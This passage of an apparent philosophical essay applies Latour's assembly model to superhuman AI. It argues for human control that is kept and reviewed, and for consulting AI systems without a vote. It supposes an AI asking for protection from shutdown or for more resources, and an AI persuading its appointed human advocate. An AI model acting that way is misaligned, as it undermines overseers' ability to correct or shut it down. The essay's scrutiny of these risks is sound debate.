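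Burnham's "always" would have troubled Latour, who wanted every settlement to remain open to revision. Kruger, too, might suspect that it protects a fixed idea of the human. But Latour could accept a different argument for human control, one that doesn't depend on such an idea. A collective that keeps control of a superhuman AI can decide to give it more freedom later, whereas one that gives up control may never be able to take it back. If the cycle is meant to let losers return, the members should be most reluctant to make the one decision that could end all later ones. This argument supports keeping control for now and reviewing it regularly, but it doesn't justify Burnham's "always".

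### Hearing an AI without obeying it

The same argument leaves room to give AI systems some standing. Salib and Goldstein would give them rights to contract and own property so that they have less reason to fight. Latour's procedure suggests another reason, that an assembly learns more by hearing complaints than by refusing to hear them. For example, an AI might be right when it reports that two of its instructions conflict or that a planned change would damage its work.

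Under Latour's two powers, the council could consult an AI as part of the power to take into account, but exclude it from the vote on ranking. That exclusion would be harder to justify if AI systems turned out to be beings that people can wrong. Deleting one would then be irreversible, like losing the salmon run, unless somebody had kept a copy. The council would therefore have a reason to keep copies while it remained unclear whether AI systems can be wronged.

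The strength of an AI's claim to a seat might also depend on how people built it. If Russell's design succeeded completely, the machine would have no interests of its own to press, and it would use a seat only to ask for better information about what humans want. If an AI sincerely asked for more resources or for protection from shutdown, that would show that its builders had not followed his first principle or had failed to carry it out. The council would then have good reason both to listen to the request and to be careful about granting it.

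Listening is also risky when the speaker is the most persuasive member. The council could limit the AI's messages, delay the vote, and appoint a human to present the AI's case, as biologists do for the salmon. But that person would spend more time alone with the AI than anyone else on the council.
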